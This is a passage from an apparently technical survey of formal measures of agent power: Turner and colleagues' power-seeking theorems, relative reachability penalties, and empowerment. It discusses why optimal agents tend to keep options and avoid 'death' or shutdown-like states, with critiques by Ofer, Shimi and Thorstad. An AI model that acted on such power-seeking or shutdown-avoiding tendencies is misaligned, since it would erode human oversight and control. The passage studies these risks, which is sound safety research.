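The proof is short enough to give for a single reward function. Let $A$ be the smaller set of options and $B$ the larger one, and let $\phi$ be the exchange of states, so that $\phi A$ is the copy of $A$ inside $B$. Write $V_A(R)$ for the best value that any option in $A$ achieves under $R$. Now suppose that $R$ favours the smaller set, which means that $V_A(R) > V_B(R)$. Exchanging the rewards in the same way gives a new function, $\phi R$, and

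$$V_B(\phi R) \;\ge\; V_{\phi A}(\phi R) \;=\; V_A(R) \;>\; V_B(R) \;\ge\; V_{\phi A}(R) \;=\; V_A(\phi R)$$

The two "at least" signs hold because $B$ contains the copy, so it can't do worse. The equalities hold because moving the options and the rewards together changes nothing, and because making the same exchange twice restores the original. The ends of the chain show that $\phi R$ favours the larger set.

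So every reward function that favours the smaller set has a partner in the same orbit that favours the larger one. No two functions share a partner, because repeating the exchange returns the original function. At least as many functions in the orbit therefore favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. For distributions, the argument is the same with averages in place of single values.

In the orbit of 56, the exchange turns each of the 20 functions that favour going left into one that favours going right. The larger set's lead comes from five other functions that favour going right and are not the partner of any function that favours going left. One of them puts the reward of 1 in the upper-right room and 0.8 in the lower-left room. After the exchange, the 1 is in the upper-left room and the 0.8 is in the lower-right room. The agent still goes right, because 0.8 at every step is worth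 more to it than 1 every other step.

Proposition 6.9 extends the result to actions. Suppose the options after action $a$ contain a copy of the options after action $a'$. If the agent can't return to its current state after taking $a'$, then $a$ leads to at least as much POWER as $a'$ for most distributions. And if the states beyond $a$ and $a'$ can be reached only through those two actions, then $a$ is also at least as likely to be optimal for most distributions. Without that second condition, exchanging the rewards could make some third action the best one. In the eight-state example, the exchange doesn't change the terminal state's reward, so if going left was better than the terminal state before the exchange, going right is better than it afterward.

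Both conditions hold in the example, so going right tends to be optimal compared with going left and to lead to more POWER. If the larger set also has a non-dominated option outside the copy, the reverse claim fails, and the larger set has a strict advantage under independent, identically distributed, continuous rewards whenever $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Permuting such a reward distribution leaves it unchanged, so the advantage holds for the distribution itself, not just for most of its permutations. With uniform rewards and $\gamma$ close to 1, going right is best for about 47 per cent of reward functions, going left for 29 per cent and the terminal state for 24 per cent. At $\gamma = 0$, the agent cares only about the next state, and each action is best for a third of reward functions.

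The propositions apply to some everyday choices. On AXRP, Turner imagined somebody who needs groceries and can either ask a friend for a lift or tell the friend to get lost. Anything this person could do after ending the friendship has a counterpart if they keep the friend, who can also give them lifts. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Breaking the vase immediately would strictly reduce what the robot can do, so optimal policies tend to avoid it.

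The result holds for every reward distribution and every discount rate, so nobody has to defend the uniform distribution or any other. But it requires a demanding condition on the environment, which Turner called "pretty delicate" in the interview. Suppose the left side were a loop of three rooms in which the agent could never stop, while the right side stayed as it is. The agent would have one option on the left and two non-dominated options on the right, and under uniform rewards a patient agent would have a POWER of about 1/2 on the left and 2/3 on the right. But no exchange of states can turn a loop of three rooms into anything possible with two rooms, so neither proposition applies. Turner suspected, but had not proved, that changing a transition probability by something like 0.0001 shouldn't overturn the conclusion. Tarsney has a similar reservation about the power-seeking theorems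 in general, because they make substantial assumptions about the agent's situation.

For agents that care only about their long-run average reward, the paper has a less demanding version of the theorem, based on where agents end up. Even where the propositions apply, they don't determine how likely each member of an orbit is. Turner and colleagues accept that some members may be more likely than others in practice, and Thorstad doubts that much can be inferred from the vote about how any particular agent will behave.

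### Powers an agent cannot use

POWER assumes that the agent always finds the best policy. Turner and colleagues themselves point out an awkward consequence. Under some policy, a person buys the winning lottery ticket, so an optimal policy for getting rich would include buying it, but hardly anyone would say that the person has the power to win the lottery.

Part of the problem is how one models a lottery. If the draw happens after the agent buys a ticket, the MDP can treat it as a random event. Every ticket then has the same tiny chance of winning, no policy does better than that, and POWER is as low as it should be. The objection matters when the winning action is already fixed but the agent doesn't know which it is. This is common. For example, a safe has a definite combination, and a disease may have a cure that nobody has found.

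The paper's example has a starting state with $10^{10^{10}}$ actions, a number with ten billion zeros. Half of them lead to a left-hand state and half to a right-hand state. From the left-hand state, half of the actions lead to one terminal state and half to another. From the right-hand state, one action leads to a third terminal state, one leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. An agent that begins by trying actions at random will soon find the first, second and fifth terminal states, but it will almost certainly never find the third or fourth.

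The right-hand state has three outcomes and the left-hand state has two, so Proposition 6.6 ranks the right higher. With uniform rewards and $\gamma$ close to 1, the right-hand state scores 3/4 and the left-hand state 2/3. Yet this agent has a real choice only in the left-hand state.

Turner and colleagues respond with a version of POWER that depends on what the agent knows how to do. They add a function, pol, that takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns the policy the agent would use. Informally, this is the best policy the agent knows about. The new measure averages the value of that policy instead of the optimal one. If pol always returns an optimal policy, the result is ordinary POWER.

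The ranking now reverses. An agent that doesn't know about the two rare actions can choose between two outcomes on the left, for a score of 2/3, but gets whatever the fifth terminal state has to offer on the right, for a score of 1/2. At the starting state, the score rises as the agent learns:

| What the agent knows | Outcomes it can choose between | POWER at the start, uniform rewards, $\gamma = 1$ |
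|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | None | 1/2 |
| Everything except the two rare actions | 3 | 3/4 |
| Everything | 5 | 5/6 |

An agent can thus gain power either by moving to a better state or by getting better at finding policies. A locksmith has more options in front of a safe than an untrained burglar does, but ordinary POWER gives them the same score if the same actions are physically available to both.

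This is a good answer to the lottery objection, but it gives up some of what made POWER attractive. The original measure needs only an environment, a discount rate and a distribution over reward functions. The revised one also needs a description of how the agent would pursue every reward function in the distribution, including goals it has never had. Proposition 6.6 also doesn't carry over unchanged. The right-hand state contains a copy of the left-hand state's options but scores lower, because the agent can't find the copy.

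Turner's later dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extended the theorems from optimal policies to a wide range of other decision-making procedures. The procedure must be "retargetable", which roughly means that changing its settings, such as the goal it is given, can redirect it from one outcome to another. An agent that never finds the two rare actions, whatever its goal, isn't retargetable towards the outcomes they lead to. On AXRP, Turner likewise accepted that an agent won't seek power if it knows how to bring about some outcomes but not the ones that involve seeking power.

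## Counting reachable outcomes, and when two outcomes differ

Another way to count an agent's options is to list the states it can reach. This doesn't involve reward functions or channel capacity, but it requires choosing among several meanings of "can reach" and deciding when two states are different enough to count separately.

### Possible, reliable and soon

Suppose an agent might want to reach any of three places. The first is across a gap. Only one jump in a hundred succeeds, and a failed jump leaves the agent at the bottom for good. The second is behind a sticky door that opens on half of all tries. The third is 20 steps away along a safe path.

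In the weakest sense, a state is reachable if some way of acting gets the agent there with positive probability. All three places pass this test. Turner and colleagues rightly use this sense in the conditions of Proposition 6.9, which require certain parts of the environment to be completely separate, so even a one-in-a-million link would violate them. But this sense is too generous for counting options, because the far side of the gap counts as much as the end of the path.

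To be stricter, one can ask for the highest probability of ever arriving that any policy achieves, and one can also discount late arrivals. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

Here $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount rate. A run that never reaches $y$ contributes 0. As $\gamma_r$ approaches 1, $R$ approaches the highest probability of ever reaching $y$ from $x$, so the same formula covers both the reliable and the discounted senses.

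With the sticky door, each try takes one step, and after a failed try the agent is back where it started. For $\gamma_r = 0.9$, this gives $R = 0.9 \times (\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 R)$, so $R \approx 0.82$.

| Place | Possible? | Highest probability of ever arriving | Discounted, $\gamma_r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the gap | Yes | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Behind the sticky door | Yes | 1 | 0.82 |
| End of the 20-step path | Yes | 1 | 0.12 |

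An open-loop agent can reach the same states as a closed-loop agent. If a policy reaches a state with positive probability, repeating the actions from one successful run also reaches it with positive probability. The last two columns do depend on the type of agent, because the formula contains a maximum over policies. Krakovna and colleagues describe $R(x;y)$ as the value of the optimal policy for an agent that gets a reward of 1 for reaching $y$ and 0 otherwise.

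Counting reliably reachable states already uses the best policy for each of many goals. The set of goals is unusual in that it has one goal per state, and a single visit satisfies each goal. The average of the reachability $R(x;y)$ over all states $y$ is closely related to POWER. Like POWER, it can overstate what the agent can achieve with a single policy, since each target gets its own best policy. At a fork in the road, both destinations have a reachability of 1, although the agent can only go to one of them.

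### Relative reachability

Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind wanted to stop agents from causing unnecessary damage, such as breaking a vase while carrying a box across a room. Their method subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward. The penalty depends on how the current state compares with a baseline, such as the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing.

One possible penalty is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline, $1 - R$. Unfortunately, this is already at its maximum after any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase can break another ninety-nine at no extra cost. Krakovna and colleagues instead use relative reachability, which is the average loss of reachability over all states. For a current state $s$ and a baseline $s'$,

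$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{y \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s';y) - R(s;y),\ 0\big)$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. The inner maximum means that gains in reachability don't make up for losses.

Their worked example has two vases and therefore four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. With both intact, the agent can reach all four states. After breaking the first vase, it can only stay where it is or break the second, so it has lost two of the four states and the penalty is 1/2. With discounting, the penalty is $(1+\gamma_r)/4$, because one of the lost states was a step away.

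If only the first vase is broken and the baseline is the state in which only the second is broken, the penalty is 1/4, because relative reachability depends on which states the agent has lost as well as how many. Both states leave exactly two states within reach, so a count of reachable states is the same for both. Empowerment is also the same, at 1 bit, if the agent is also free to do nothing. Krakovna and colleagues object to penalising a loss of empowerment for this reason, since an agent could destroy one thing and replace it with another without changing the score.

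They tested the penalties in small grid worlds. In one, an agent has to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays stuck. Pushing it the other way takes slightly longer but leaves it movable. Either push makes the exact starting position unreachable, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. The agents with the simple penalty took the shortest route whichever baseline they had. The agents with relative reachability took the longer route, because a box in the corner puts many more states out of reach than a box that can still be moved.

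The exact calculation compares every pair of states, which is impractical in worlds much larger than these tiny ones. Krakovna and her colleagues suggest using a set of representative states instead. They also compare their measure, relative reachability, with attainable utility, a measure by Turner and two co-authors that uses arbitrary reward functions in place of target states. Under certain conditions, relative reachability is the special case of attainable utility with one reward function for each state.

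### Where an agent ends up in the long run

A very patient agent cares little about how soon it gets somewhere and a great deal about where it stays. For such agents, Turner and colleagues replace visit distributions with recurrent state distributions, which give the share of time a policy spends in each state in the long run:

$$\mathbf{d}^{\pi,s} = \lim_{\gamma \to 1} (1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma)$$

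The factor $1-\gamma$ scales the discounted visits so that they sum to 1. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the weight on visits the agent makes before settling into its long-run behavior goes to 0.

In the eight-state example, the 11 visit distributions from the start reduce to six recurrent state distributions. The agent can end up in the terminal state, the lower-left room, the lower-right room or the upper-right room, or it can divide its time equally between the two left-hand rooms or between the two right-hand rooms. Dividing its time between the right-hand rooms is still dominated, so only five of the six matter.

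An average-optimal policy maximises the long-run average reward, which is the sum of each state's share times its reward. Theorem 6.13 is about two sets of recurrent state distributions, $D$ and $D'$, and has two conditions:

1. $D$ contains a copy of $D'$, obtained by swapping pairs of states.
2. The other non-dominated recurrent state distributions spend no time in any state that members of $D$ or $D'$ visit.

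If both hold, then for most reward functions (in the orbit sense), $D$ is at least as likely as $D'$ to contain an optimal long-run outcome. The proof pairs up reward functions as in the proof of Proposition 6.9. The second condition again rules out interference from a third option.

The theorem's advantage over Proposition 6.9 is that the path to the agent's long-run behaviour doesn't matter. For example, a short corridor on the left might end at two terminal rooms, and a long, winding corridor on the right at three. The agent arrives at different times on the two sides, so no swap of states turns the left-hand visit distributions into right-hand ones. The theorem still applies because only the long-run outcomes count, and there are two on the left and three on the right. If the rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, going right is average-optimal for 60 per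 cent of reward functions.

Turner and colleagues expect the symmetry to be fairly common because physical spaces are regular. A robot that can move freely around any of three similar rooms has three similar sets of long-run outcomes. But the theorem doesn't cover every case in which one side looks better. It still doesn't apply to the comparison between the loop of three rooms and a pair of rooms where the agent can settle, because the only long-run outcome in the loop is that the agent spends a third of its time in each room.

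The theorem also concerns where agents end up, not the route they take. It implies that average-optimal robots tend not to idle forever in one particular spot in the middle of a room, since there are many other spots, but they may still cross that spot repeatedly. Predicting a specific action requires a state where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes. The result applies to agents that care only about their long-run average reward. Turner and his co-authors left it to future work to connect this with what is optimal for agents that are merely very patient.

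### Randomness that breaks the symmetry

Swapping states changes which state gets which share of the agent's time, but not the size of the shares. This is why irregular randomness is a problem for the theorem.

Suppose the left-hand door leads to a fair coin toss, which sends the agent to one of two final rooms. The right-hand door lets the agent choose among three coin tosses, each between two other rooms, but these coins land heads 51 per cent of the time. With independent uniform rewards, going right is best for about three quarters of reward functions, much as it would be if all the coins were fair. But no relabelling of rooms turns a 50–50 split into a 51–49 split, so the right doesn't contain a copy of the left and the theorem doesn't apply. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and hope later results will cover sets that are "almost similar". For now, this is a gap in the proof method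 and not evidence that the tendency to favour more options disappears.

Tarsney found a different difficulty, which arises even when the copy exists. In a noisy world an agent can't simply choose an outcome, so Tarsney defines power by the set of lotteries within reach, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. One choice in the paper looks like this:

| Choice | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
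|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery for going up into the first lottery for going down. Going down therefore offers a copy of the lottery for going up, plus another lottery. But the agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it prefers outcome 2, and a randomly chosen goal is equally likely to produce either preference. The additional lottery only makes going down better for agents that would have gone down anyway.

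This is consistent with Turner's theorem, which allows ties, but it shows that an extra lottery is not like an extra room. In a deterministic world, each additional final state is the best outcome under some goals, whereas an additional lottery may not make any more goals favour the larger set. Tarsney proves a strict tendency towards the larger set only under the stronger condition that the copy lies entirely in the interior of that set. This means the agent could start from any lottery in the copy and shift a little probability between outcomes in any way.

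### The pixel-flipping example

All these results take the list of states or outcomes as given. Turner later described an example in which the list changes even though the world and the agent's abilities stay the same.

An agent watches a black-and-white image through a webcam for 50 steps, and at each step it chooses one pixel to flip. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", and nothing it does afterwards affects what the webcam shows. If it flips the second pixel instead, it can go on flipping pixels.

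Suppose the image is 100 by 100, so it has 10,000 pixels. If the agent flips the first pixel, it dies, and only one sequence of images can follow. If it flips the second, there are $10{,}000^{49} = 10^{196}$ possible sequences. Suppose also that the agent's goal assigns a utility to each complete sequence of images, which Turner calls an observation history. Across all permutations of such a goal, each of these $10^{196}+1$ histories has the highest utility among them equally often. The history in which the agent dies is therefore strictly best in at most one permutation out of every $10^{196}+1$.

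The counts would be lopsided even if flipping the first pixel didn't kill the agent. If it only restricted the agent to two pixels from then on, $2^{49}$ histories would remain, or about 560 trillion. The histories available after flipping the second pixel would still contain more than $10^{181}$ separate copies of that set.

A smaller image makes it easier to compare different kinds of goal. With 2 by 2 pixels, Turner's counts are as follows:

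| What a goal can depend on | Outcomes after flipping pixel 1 | Outcomes after flipping pixel 2 | Share of permutations for which pixel 2 is at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sequence of images | 1 | $4^{49}$, about $3 \times 10^{29}$ | At least $4^{49}/(4^{49}+1)$ |
| The final state | 1 | 16 | At least 16/17 |
| The images and the agent's own actions | $4^{49}$ | $4^{49}$ | No general tendency either way |

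The middle row describes an MDP in which the agent stays in its final state forever and maximises its average reward, so the images along the way make no difference. The number 16 counts the possible patterns of four pixels. But an agent that has to flip exactly one pixel at every step always makes 50 flips, which change an even number of pixels overall, so only eight of the patterns are reachable and the bound should be 8/9. To reach all 16, the agent would need the option of leaving the image unchanged. Either way, the tendency is far weaker than in the top row.

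In the bottom row, neither first move is favoured by more goals than the other. A goal over action-observation histories can depend on which buttons the agent pressed, even when the buttons had no effect. A dead agent can still press any of four buttons at each of 49 steps, so both first moves leave the same number of histories. Pairing these histories one to one turns every goal that favours one move into a goal that favours the other. Turner describes optimal behaviour for typical goals of this kind as "random twitching".

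The agent has no more control in the bottom row than in the top one, but its goals can depend on more things. Turner took this to mean that an agent with a randomly chosen goal over observation histories could be much more dangerous than one with a randomly chosen reward function over states. In 2023 Turner added a note to the example that called the technical claims correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner's main reason was that the reward function used to train a system is not the system's goal, so we can't learn how likely various goals are by counting reward functions.

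### The action log

A critic who writes under the name Ofer turned the disappearing tendency into an objection to POWER. The argument runs as follows:

1. Imagine a world in which every state has the same number of branches and no two branches ever meet again. The future looks alike from every state, so if rewards are independent and identically distributed, every state has the same POWER.
2. Take any environment with a fixed set of actions and add a log of the agent's actions to the state. The log has no effect on anything else.
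3. Two different sequences of actions now always lead to different states, because the logs differ. The environment has become a tree of the kind in step 1.
4. So every state has the same POWER, even if some of them would ordinarily count as death or imprisonment.

Such a tree never ends, so the finite models in the POWER paper don't cover it. But if there is a deadline, the reasoning still works for any two states at the same step.

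In a variant of the three-step walk, stepping left on the first move breaks the agent, which then stays at −1 whatever it tries. Stepping left leads to one final state and stepping right leads to three, so if the final states have independent rewards, 75 per cent of goals favour stepping right. If we add a log of attempted moves, each first step leads to four final states, because the two remaining attempts can be logged in four ways even when the agent is broken. With independent rewards for all eight final states, only half of the goals favour stepping right.

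Ofer found it absurd that a harmless logger could make instrumental convergence disappear. Turner agreed with the calculation but not the conclusion. The original reward functions ignore the log, so each gives the same reward to all four versions of the broken agent. If these functions are carried over to the new environment, 75 per cent of them still favour stepping right. The figure falls to half only if they are replaced with a new pool of goals, most of which depend on the log's contents. Turner accepted that there is no instrumental convergence for that pool.

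Turner is right on this point. The logger leaves behaviour unchanged for every goal the agent could have had before. But Ofer's argument does show that POWER with independent rewards for every state can change when someone adds irrelevant detail to the description, so equal POWER everywhere is no evidence that an agent with a realistic goal would be indifferent between survival and destruction.

Ofer also argued that real environments may already contain such logs. A security camera records what a robot does, and if the laws of physics are deterministic and reversible, the past can generally be worked out from the present state of the world. Turner replied that a camera stops recording a robot's choices once somebody blows up the robot, whereas the imaginary logger would "supernaturally" keep recording them. Ofer responded with the example of a robot shut in a sealed box. It can no longer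 affect anything outside, which is much like being dead, but its movements inside the box still lead to different states of the world. In the discussion of pixel-flipping, Turner accepted that a world with reversible dynamics is essentially like the bottom row of the table, provided that the agent can see the whole state.

Ofer's solution was to weight goals by how likely an AI system is to have them, with simpler goals being more likely. A log is a tiny part of the world, so a simple goal would probably not depend on it. Turner pointed out that POWER can be calculated for such a distribution too, but doubted that it would have the effect Ofer wanted, because some goals that depend on the log, such as "Begin with these three actions", are also very simple.

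Nobody in the exchange proved what happens under a simplicity weighting. One of Turner's co-authors tried to show that the results would mostly still hold, because a goal that doesn't favour power has many permutations that do, each only slightly more complicated than the original. But picking out one of $N$ permutations takes about $\log_2 N$ bits, and a simplicity weighting typically halves a goal's probability for each additional bit. The $N$ permutations together may then be no more probable than the original goal, and the co-author withdrew the claim.

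### Who decides what counts as a state

The log is only one way to change the number of states. In Pac-Man, being caught by the red ghost leads to a "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can reach many other states. Someone could say that "game over" is an enormous number of states that look the same to us, in which case most goals would favour getting caught.

Turner replied that this isn't a free choice. A learning agent receives observations in some format, such as game screens, and outputs actions in some format, such as numbers that the game program reads. If the next observation depends only on the current observation and action, these formats and the rules of the game together determine the MDP. So whether the red ghost's "game over" is one state or five googolplex is a factual question about the agent's inputs, and five googolplex is the wrong answer. Turner accepted that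 if it were right, and reward functions could assign different rewards to all those states, optimal policies would tend to get caught.

Adam Shimi, who gave Turner feedback on drafts, thought this only moved the subjective choice to an earlier stage, because someone still has to choose the formats. One could merge everything that happens after escaping the ghost into a single state called "live happily ever after", so that escaping would leave no more options than getting caught. But Shimi didn't think every choice was acceptable. A model with too few states performs badly and one with too many is unwieldy, so the sensible models probably lie in between and resemble one another in the ways that matter for power-seeking.

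Shimi also worried that one might have to run optimal agents to find out which MDP they were using, which would defeat the purpose of a theory meant to give advance warning. Turner said that the formats and the dynamics are enough to identify the MDP. There need not be a single correct architecture. To make a prediction, one combines the dynamics of the world with one's beliefs about which architecture people will build and which reward functions it will have.

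Turner's reply works for a system that already exists, because its inputs and outputs are matters of fact and a critic can't multiply its states at will. Shimi's point still applies to systems nobody has built, where the number of states depends on a forecast about engineering. Turner suspected the choice of format would make little difference in practice, but didn't claim to have shown it.

Even for an existing system, the format only limits what a reward function could depend on. A camera with a few thousand pixels can produce far more images than there are atoms in the universe, and most of the differences between them are specks of dust or changes in the light. Each image is a separate state in the architecture, but hardly any goal that somebody would give a robot depends on such differences. A pool of goals with independent rewards for every image is therefore strange, even though the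 list of images is objective.

Thorstad makes a similar point with a case called Dreamland, which replaces the terminal state in the eight-state example with a large network of states. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step, but it can never leave the network, and all it does there is count sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the rooms on either side. Turner's theorems then imply that most goals favour Dreamland.

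For a patient agent with uniform independent rewards, if the terminal state becomes a Dreamland of 100 states, the share of reward functions that favour it rises from about 24 per cent to about 97 per cent. If all 100 states always have the same reward as one another, the share drops back to about 24 per cent.

Thorstad uses this to pose a dilemma. If agents would go to Dreamland, telling them about it would be an easy remedy for power-seeking. If they would see that the sheep are much alike, the number of states was never a good guide to what they would do. Turner's reply to the Pac-Man objection suggests that whether the sheep count as different options depends on whether the agent's rewards can differ from one sheep to the next. That answer is coherent, but it concedes much of Thorstad's point, because counting the options in Dreamland then requires knowing something about the agent's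 goals, which a diagram of states and actions doesn't include.

Measuring how similar states are doesn't by itself solve the problem of near-duplicates. In an appendix, Krakovna and colleagues define a version of reachability that gives partial credit for reaching a state similar to the target, and more credit for closer matches. They intended it for large worlds, where an agent may never be in exactly the same state twice. But the average still includes each target separately, so an agent that could reach only one of the 100 sheep-counting states would receive almost full credit for all of them.

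To correct for this, one would also have to give each sheep-counting state about a hundredth of the weight of an ordinary state. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states because people care more about being able to reach some than others. They propose learning the weights from human feedback.

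## What changes when the agent can observe before it acts

In a deterministic world, an agent that knows the rules and its starting state can turn any policy into a fixed list of actions that leads to the same states and rewards. It loses nothing by fixing its actions in advance, so open-loop and closed-loop empowerment are equal in the deterministic example in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*.

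This stops working at the first chance event, because the agent can't write down its next action without knowing how the event turned out. Suppose the agent will see a signal $o$ and then take an action $a$, and let $V(a,o)$ be the reward it can expect. Then

$$\max_a \mathbb{E}_o\left[V(a,o)\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_o\left[\max_a V(a,o)\right]$$

The left-hand side is the most an agent can achieve with a fixed plan, which uses the same action for every signal. The right-hand side is the most it can achieve by observing the signal first and then choosing the best action. The two sides are equal if one action is best for every signal. Otherwise, the difference between them is the value of observing.

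The agent's knowledge of the world's state matters, not just whether the world is deterministic. If someone set a hidden switch yesterday, its position today isn't random, but an agent that doesn't know the position is no better off than if a coin toss were about to decide it.

### A signal room and a noisy corridor

Suppose an agent could be in one of three places.

In the signal room, a red or green light comes on with equal probability, and then the agent presses "left" or "right". If the light is red, "left" leads to room A and "right" to room B. If it is green, "left" leads to B and "right" to A.

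The noisy corridor has no light. The action "left" takes the agent to the left-hand end with probability 0.9 and to the right-hand end otherwise, and "right" does the opposite.

The last place is an off state, where nothing the agent does has any effect.

The agent stays wherever it ends up, so its long-run average reward is the reward of that end state. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the higher of two rewards averages 2/3 and the lower averages 1/3.

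| Measure | Signal room | Noisy corridor | Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop empowerment | 0 bits | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |
| Closed-loop empowerment | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |
| Best value from fixed sequences | 1/2 | 0.633 | 1/2 |
| Best value from policies | 2/3 | 0.633 | 1/2 |
| Possible end states | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The scores for the signal room apply before the light comes on. An agent that must choose a button then reaches A half the time whichever button it picks, so its choice carries no information about where it ends up. Closed-loop empowerment uses policies instead of action sequences as the inputs to the channel. One policy always leads to A ("left" on red, "right" on green) and another always leads to B, which gives 1 bit.

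In the corridor, the agent gets the higher reward nine times in ten, so its average reward is $0.9 \times 2/3 + 0.1 \times 1/3 \approx 0.633$. Observing makes no difference because the agent makes only one choice and sees nothing useful beforehand.

A fixed sequence of actions does better in the corridor than in the signal room, while the reverse is true for a policy. Open-loop empowerment gives the signal room the same score as being switched off, even though an agent that can see the light can choose between two outcomes there with certainty. The number of possible end states is the same for the signal room and the corridor. Krakovna and colleagues' reachability distinguishes them, because the best policy is certain to reach whichever room it aims for from the signal room, but reaches a chosen end of the corridor with probability only 0.9.

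### Bits and rewards

The table combines two separate choices: whether the agent can respond to what it sees, and whether we measure the result in bits or in reward. Standard empowerment is open-loop and measured in bits, while POWER is policy-based and measured in reward, so comparing them changes both choices at once. The other two combinations are closed-loop empowerment, which measures policies in bits, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, which assigns a utility to fixed plans.

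In this example, the ranking of the three places depends only on whether the agent can respond. Measuring in reward instead of bits changes the numbers but not the ranking.

Capacity and average best value can rank two situations differently. Suppose another corridor has four ends and four buttons. Each button leads to its own end with probability 0.75 and otherwise to one of the other three at random. The capacity is 0.79 bits, less than the 1 bit that a sighted agent has in the signal room. But the best of the four rewards averages 0.8 and the other three average 0.4, so the average best value is $0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.7$, more than the sighted agent's 2/3 in the signal room. Noise reduces value less than it reduces capacity because an agent that ends up in the wrong place still gets the reward there.

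The signal room's open-loop score also depends on what we count as the outcome. If we record the colour of the light along with the final room, the score rises from 0 to 1 bit, because we can work out from the two which button the agent pressed. Recording whole paths has the same effect, since the light is part of the path. The extra bit measures how well someone could reconstruct the agent's choice afterwards. An agent that presses a button without looking still can't choose to go to A, and its best value is still 1/2.

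Observing can also help an agent correct mistakes. Suppose the agent in the two-ended corridor gets a second move, when it can either stay put or press a button again, with the same reliability as before. If it can see where it is, it stays when it has reached the end it wants and tries again when it hasn't, so it succeeds 99 times in 100. If it can't see where it is, it succeeds at most nine times in ten, however it uses the second move. Closed-loop empowerment rises to 0.92 bits and the best value from policies to 0.663, while both open-loop figures stay the same.

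### The dangerous grid

*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) gives an example in which letting later actions respond to observations changes a great deal. Salge and colleagues had guessed that it would make little difference in most settings.

Their "dangerous" grid world is an open square connected to a narrow corridor. The cells of the square alternate in colour like those of a chessboard. On one colour, only moving left or right is safe, and on the other, only moving up or down. Any other action sends the agent to a corner where it has only a small chance of escaping at each step. Even a safe move sometimes leaves the agent where it was, so it soon loses track of which colour it is on unless it observes its position, in which case it can cross the square without being sent to the corner.

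Gregor and colleagues calculated exact open-loop empowerment for sequences of one to six actions. It was low inside the square, where it fell as the sequences got longer, and highest in the corridor. An agent choosing where to go by this score would therefore stay in the corridor, even if it could see perfectly well. The number of cells in the square that an agent can reach if it observes before each action grows roughly quadratically with the number of steps, so an agent using a closed-loop score would go to the middle.

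The gap between open-loop and policy-based counts can widen as action sequences get longer. In one example, an agent passes a row of lights. At each light, one of two buttons lets it continue and the other traps it permanently, and the light's colour shows which button is safe. After the last light, the agent chooses between two final rooms. With five lights, an agent that can't see them has a 1 in 32 chance of getting through, whatever sequence it uses. Its open-loop empowerment over the end states is 1/32 of a bit, and each additional light halves it. An agent that can see the lights can choose any of the three end states (either room or the trap), so it has $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits however many lights there are.

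The paper also compared agents trained to reach as many distinguishable states as possible in ordinary grids, where the environment pushed them in a random direction after each step. Some grids were open and others had four rooms joined by narrow doors. The closed-loop agents could see where they were at every step. The open-loop agents used the same learning method, but their network received only the starting and final states. The last two columns show the effective number of states each agent could reach, which is empowerment converted from a logarithm to a count.

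| Grid | Size | Steps | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 6 | 6 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Open | 6 | 12 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Open | 10 | 10 | 3.7 | 12.6 |
| Open | 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Four rooms | 9 | 9 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| Four rooms | 15 | 15 | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| Four rooms | 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

The gap is about twofold in the smallest open grid and almost tenfold in the largest four-room grid (about 2.2 versus 5.5 bits). These grids have no traps, so the whole gap comes from the agent's ability to correct for being pushed off course.

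These are estimates from trained agents, not exact capacities. Kwon (2020), in *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited*, showed that the learning method behind them is biased in noisy worlds. The method treats the agent's whole trajectory as the option it chose, but its training signal includes only the action probabilities, not the transition probabilities. The missing term is zero only in a deterministic world, and Kwon found that training in a noisy one settles on worse solutions.

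But the missing term may not belong in a measure of control. A trajectory includes the final state, so its information about that state equals the state's entropy. If a coin toss decided which of two states the agent ended up in, Kwon's corrected quantity would be 1 bit even though the agent controlled nothing. The bias is a reason not to read 45.9 as an exact count, but it gives little reason to doubt that the closed-loop agents had much more control.

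Another experiment by Gregor and colleagues is relevant to the problem of near-duplicate states. The agent saw pairs of handwritten digits and could raise or lower each digit by one, but the particular image of each digit was picked at random. There were 3.6 billion possible pairs of images but only 100 pairs of digits. The trained agent's score corresponded to 99.5 states, because mutual information doesn't count differences that the agent can't control. It would therefore exclude differences caused by specks of dust on a camera image, but not differences in Ofer's action log, whose contents the agent does control.

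### Directed information

Gregor and colleagues measured the information between an agent's policy and where it ended up. One can also measure the information between its actions and its observations, but ordinary mutual information doesn't measure the agent's control once the agent can react to what it observes. Suppose it rains on a random half of days, and a person opens an umbrella exactly when they see rain. The umbrella and the rain share 1 bit of information, even though the person doesn't control the weather.

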